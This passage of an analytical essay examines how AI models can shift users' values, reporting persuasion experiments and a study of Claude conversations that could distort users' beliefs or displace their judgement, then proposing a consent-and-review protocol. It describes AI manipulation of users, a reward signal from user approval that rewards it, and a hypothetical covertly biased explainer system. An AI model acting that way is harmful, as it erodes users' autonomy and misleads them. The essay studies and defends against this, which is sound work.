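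However, the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way when people answer again, even without any influence. The neutral cases mixed high and low ratings, so averaging them would hide this effect. The researchers report that further analysis ruled this explanation out, but choosing at random which way the chatbot pushed would have been a stronger test. Participants found both chatbots equally convincing, and the researchers infer from this that participants did not notice the influence. This is weak evidence, since people can notice an attempt to persuade them without finding it especially convincing.

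In these experiments the researchers were trying to change people's minds, whereas *Who's in Charge?* examined ordinary use. Researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and another group had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by their potential to distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgement with the assistant's, or take over personal decisions. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. Severe potential for each of the other two was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had at least moderate potential for one of the three.

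The researchers also looked for signs that users had already come to harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that the assistant wrote and later said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no distorted value judgements. These may be rare, but they are also hard to detect this way, because one of the main signs they looked for was regret, and someone whose values have changed may not regret anything.

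Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up from users more often than average. Developers therefore cannot rely on users' immediate approval as a safeguard, and training assistants on it may make the problem worse.

### Agreeing to a step, a process or a result

Consent could prevent some of this, depending on what Marta consents to. Approving each change just before it happens would stop a system from changing her values in secret, though it would take her time and attention. But she could approve every step without approving the overall change because, like Gandhi with his weak pills, she may judge each step by values that the last one altered.

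Risks also add up even if her standards stay fixed. Suppose each of ten changes has a 5% chance of making her lose something she treasures, and she thinks each risk is worth taking. The chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and she might have refused that combined risk. A system that chooses the order of the arguments can also move her concern for Leo to either 7 or 2 while she agrees to every step.

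She could instead consent to a process, as patients do when they start therapy without knowing where it will lead. This lets her rule out methods she objects to while allowing for values she cannot appreciate yet, as Jane's music class did. But she gives up some control over the result, and the description of the process may omit whatever determines that result, such as how hard the system will search for persuasive material. The process may also change her idea of what a good process is, after which she might agree to almost anything.

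If Marta consents to the result, the system first shows her the person she would probably become, and she accepts or refuses. This is prospective endorsement, which would have saved Colin from his cult but kept Anna eating meat. It fails completely if Marta cannot understand the result, or if the system describes the result in whatever way she will like best, which would make the preview a small siren world.

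She could combine these by consenting to a process, reserving the right to stop at any step, and listing in advance a few results she refuses. The list can be short and crude because it only has to exclude disasters, not describe the best life for her. This follows Yudkowsky's idea of giving "no" more weight than "yes".

### Time to think

A slow pace gives Marta time to look for objections and talk to other people. It also lets some of the effect of a persuasive conversation wear off. If her reactions resembled those in the political experiments, more than a third of the effect would remain after a month, but only about a seventh after ten months. People forget good arguments too, so the changes that last are not necessarily the justified ones.

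Talking to others helps only if they have thought about the matter for themselves. If Marta's husband, sister and closest friend all consult the same assistant she does, she may hear its opinion four times and mistake this for independent agreement.

Waiting may harm other people. If Marta does owe Leo more, a year's delay means she ignores him for another year. It would be monstrous to make a planter who is considering whether to free his slaves reflect for a year first. So a limit on how fast people's values may change should not stop them from helping someone in the meantime. Marta can take Leo to a football match before she has decided what she owes him.

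A limit on pace can prevent a sudden conversion, but it may not stop slow influence. An assistant Marta talks to every day could change her by an amount that looks trivial each month. A reviewer has to compare her with who she was at the start, not just with who she was last month.

### Ways back

A developer can restore an assistant's old settings, but nobody can restore Marta that way, because she cannot unread a book or return to not knowing Leo. She can still save a dated description of her values, let changes expire, or give her earlier self a veto.

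A saved description helps her notice gradual change, and gives her something to return to. But if her assistant relies on it every day, it may hold her back. In the model from *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the assistant's record *M* normally follows a person's values *V*. If it never updated, and the values *E* that suit her conditions stayed the same, she would come to rest where the pull of conditions (*w*) balances the assistant's (*a*):

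*w*(*E* − *V*) = *a*(*V* − *M*), so *V* = (*wE* + *aM*)/(*w* + *a*).

With the model's default settings, she would move only a third of the way from her saved values to the ones that suit her conditions, no matter how much time she had. It is safer to store the description and consult it only during reviews.

An expiry date prevents a change from lasting just because nobody reconsidered it. Marta's new instructions to her weekend planner could lapse after six months unless she renewed them. Renewing them would take some effort, and she would be deciding with her changed values. Like Gandhi with the pill, she may refuse to give up those values, even if a manipulator put them there.

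Giving Marta's earlier self a veto would solve that problem, but it could also block improvements, just as the people of 1800 would have blocked them. She could let the veto weaken over time, unlike the nobleman's document, which had no such limit. The veto might cover any change in the first year, and later only the results she refused in advance.

People can also start with the option that lets them switch to the other later. Yudkowsky used this argument to defend extrapolating humanity's wishes together rather than giving each person a separate wish. He thought humanity could later move from the joint procedure to separate ones, but could not move back.

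### A protocol for Marta

Suppose Marta wants an AI system to help her work out what she owes Leo. The protocol below combines the three conditions, and its time limits are invented.

1. Marta writes down what she cares about and why. She names two results that she refuses, which are ceasing to love her younger children and cutting herself off from people who disagree with her. She gives a copy to Ines, an old friend who has not taken sides about Leo and does not use the system.
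2. One AI system predicts where different orders of reading and discussion would lead Marta, and never talks to her. Another supplies material and explains it, but does not see the predictions. The developers reward neither system for where she ends up.
3. Marta and Ines choose ten things for her to read, including the best case on each side, and draw lots for the order. If the predictions vary widely with the order, Ines tells Marta at the end, and Marta treats her conclusion as provisional.
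4. She spends ten Saturdays with Leo over three months.
5. For another three months, she does not discuss the subject with any AI system, but she can talk to anyone else.
6. If she still wants to change, her weekend planner gives Leo more of her time for six months. It then returns to its old settings unless she renews the change.
7. Before each renewal, she and Ines read her original description together. If Marta has reached one of the results she refused, Ines can restore the planner's old settings whatever Marta says. Otherwise Ines can delay a renewal once, by three months. Her powers end after three years.

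Whether this is worth the trouble depends on how often the changes that an adviser suggests are good. Suppose a good change is worth 1 a month for ten years and a bad one costs 2 a month. Suppose also that the protocol takes six months before any change, lets through 80% of the good changes, and stops all but 20% of the bad ones. Refusing every change is worth 0. If *p* is the share of suggested changes that are good, then:

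- accepting them at once is worth 120*p* − 240(1 − *p*);
- using the protocol is worth 0.8 × 114*p* − 0.2 × 228(1 − *p*).

| Share of suggested changes that are good | Accept at once | Use the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −132 | −4.6 |
| 60% | −24 | 36.5 |
| 90% | 84 | 77.5 |

With these figures, Marta should refuse all changes if fewer than a third are good, and follow the adviser at once if more than about 87% are. Between those points, the protocol is best. But she needs a standard for which changes are good, and her sister and the preacher would give her very different values of *p*. A persuasive adviser could also convince her that he is reliable enough to make the protocol unnecessary.

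Suppose the preacher's followers secretly built the system that explains the readings. Ines helped choose the material, so the followers cannot flood Marta with sermons, and some of their influence will fade during the three months' pause. If Marta stops loving her younger children anyway, Ines can make the planner keep Saturdays free for them, but she cannot make Marta want to spend the day with the children or stop her from going to the retreat.

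The protocol also affects Leo, who never agreed to it. After ten Saturdays, he will have begun to look forward to the next one. If Marta then decides that she owes him nothing more, the planner can return to its old settings, but Leo will have lost a routine he did not have before the trial.
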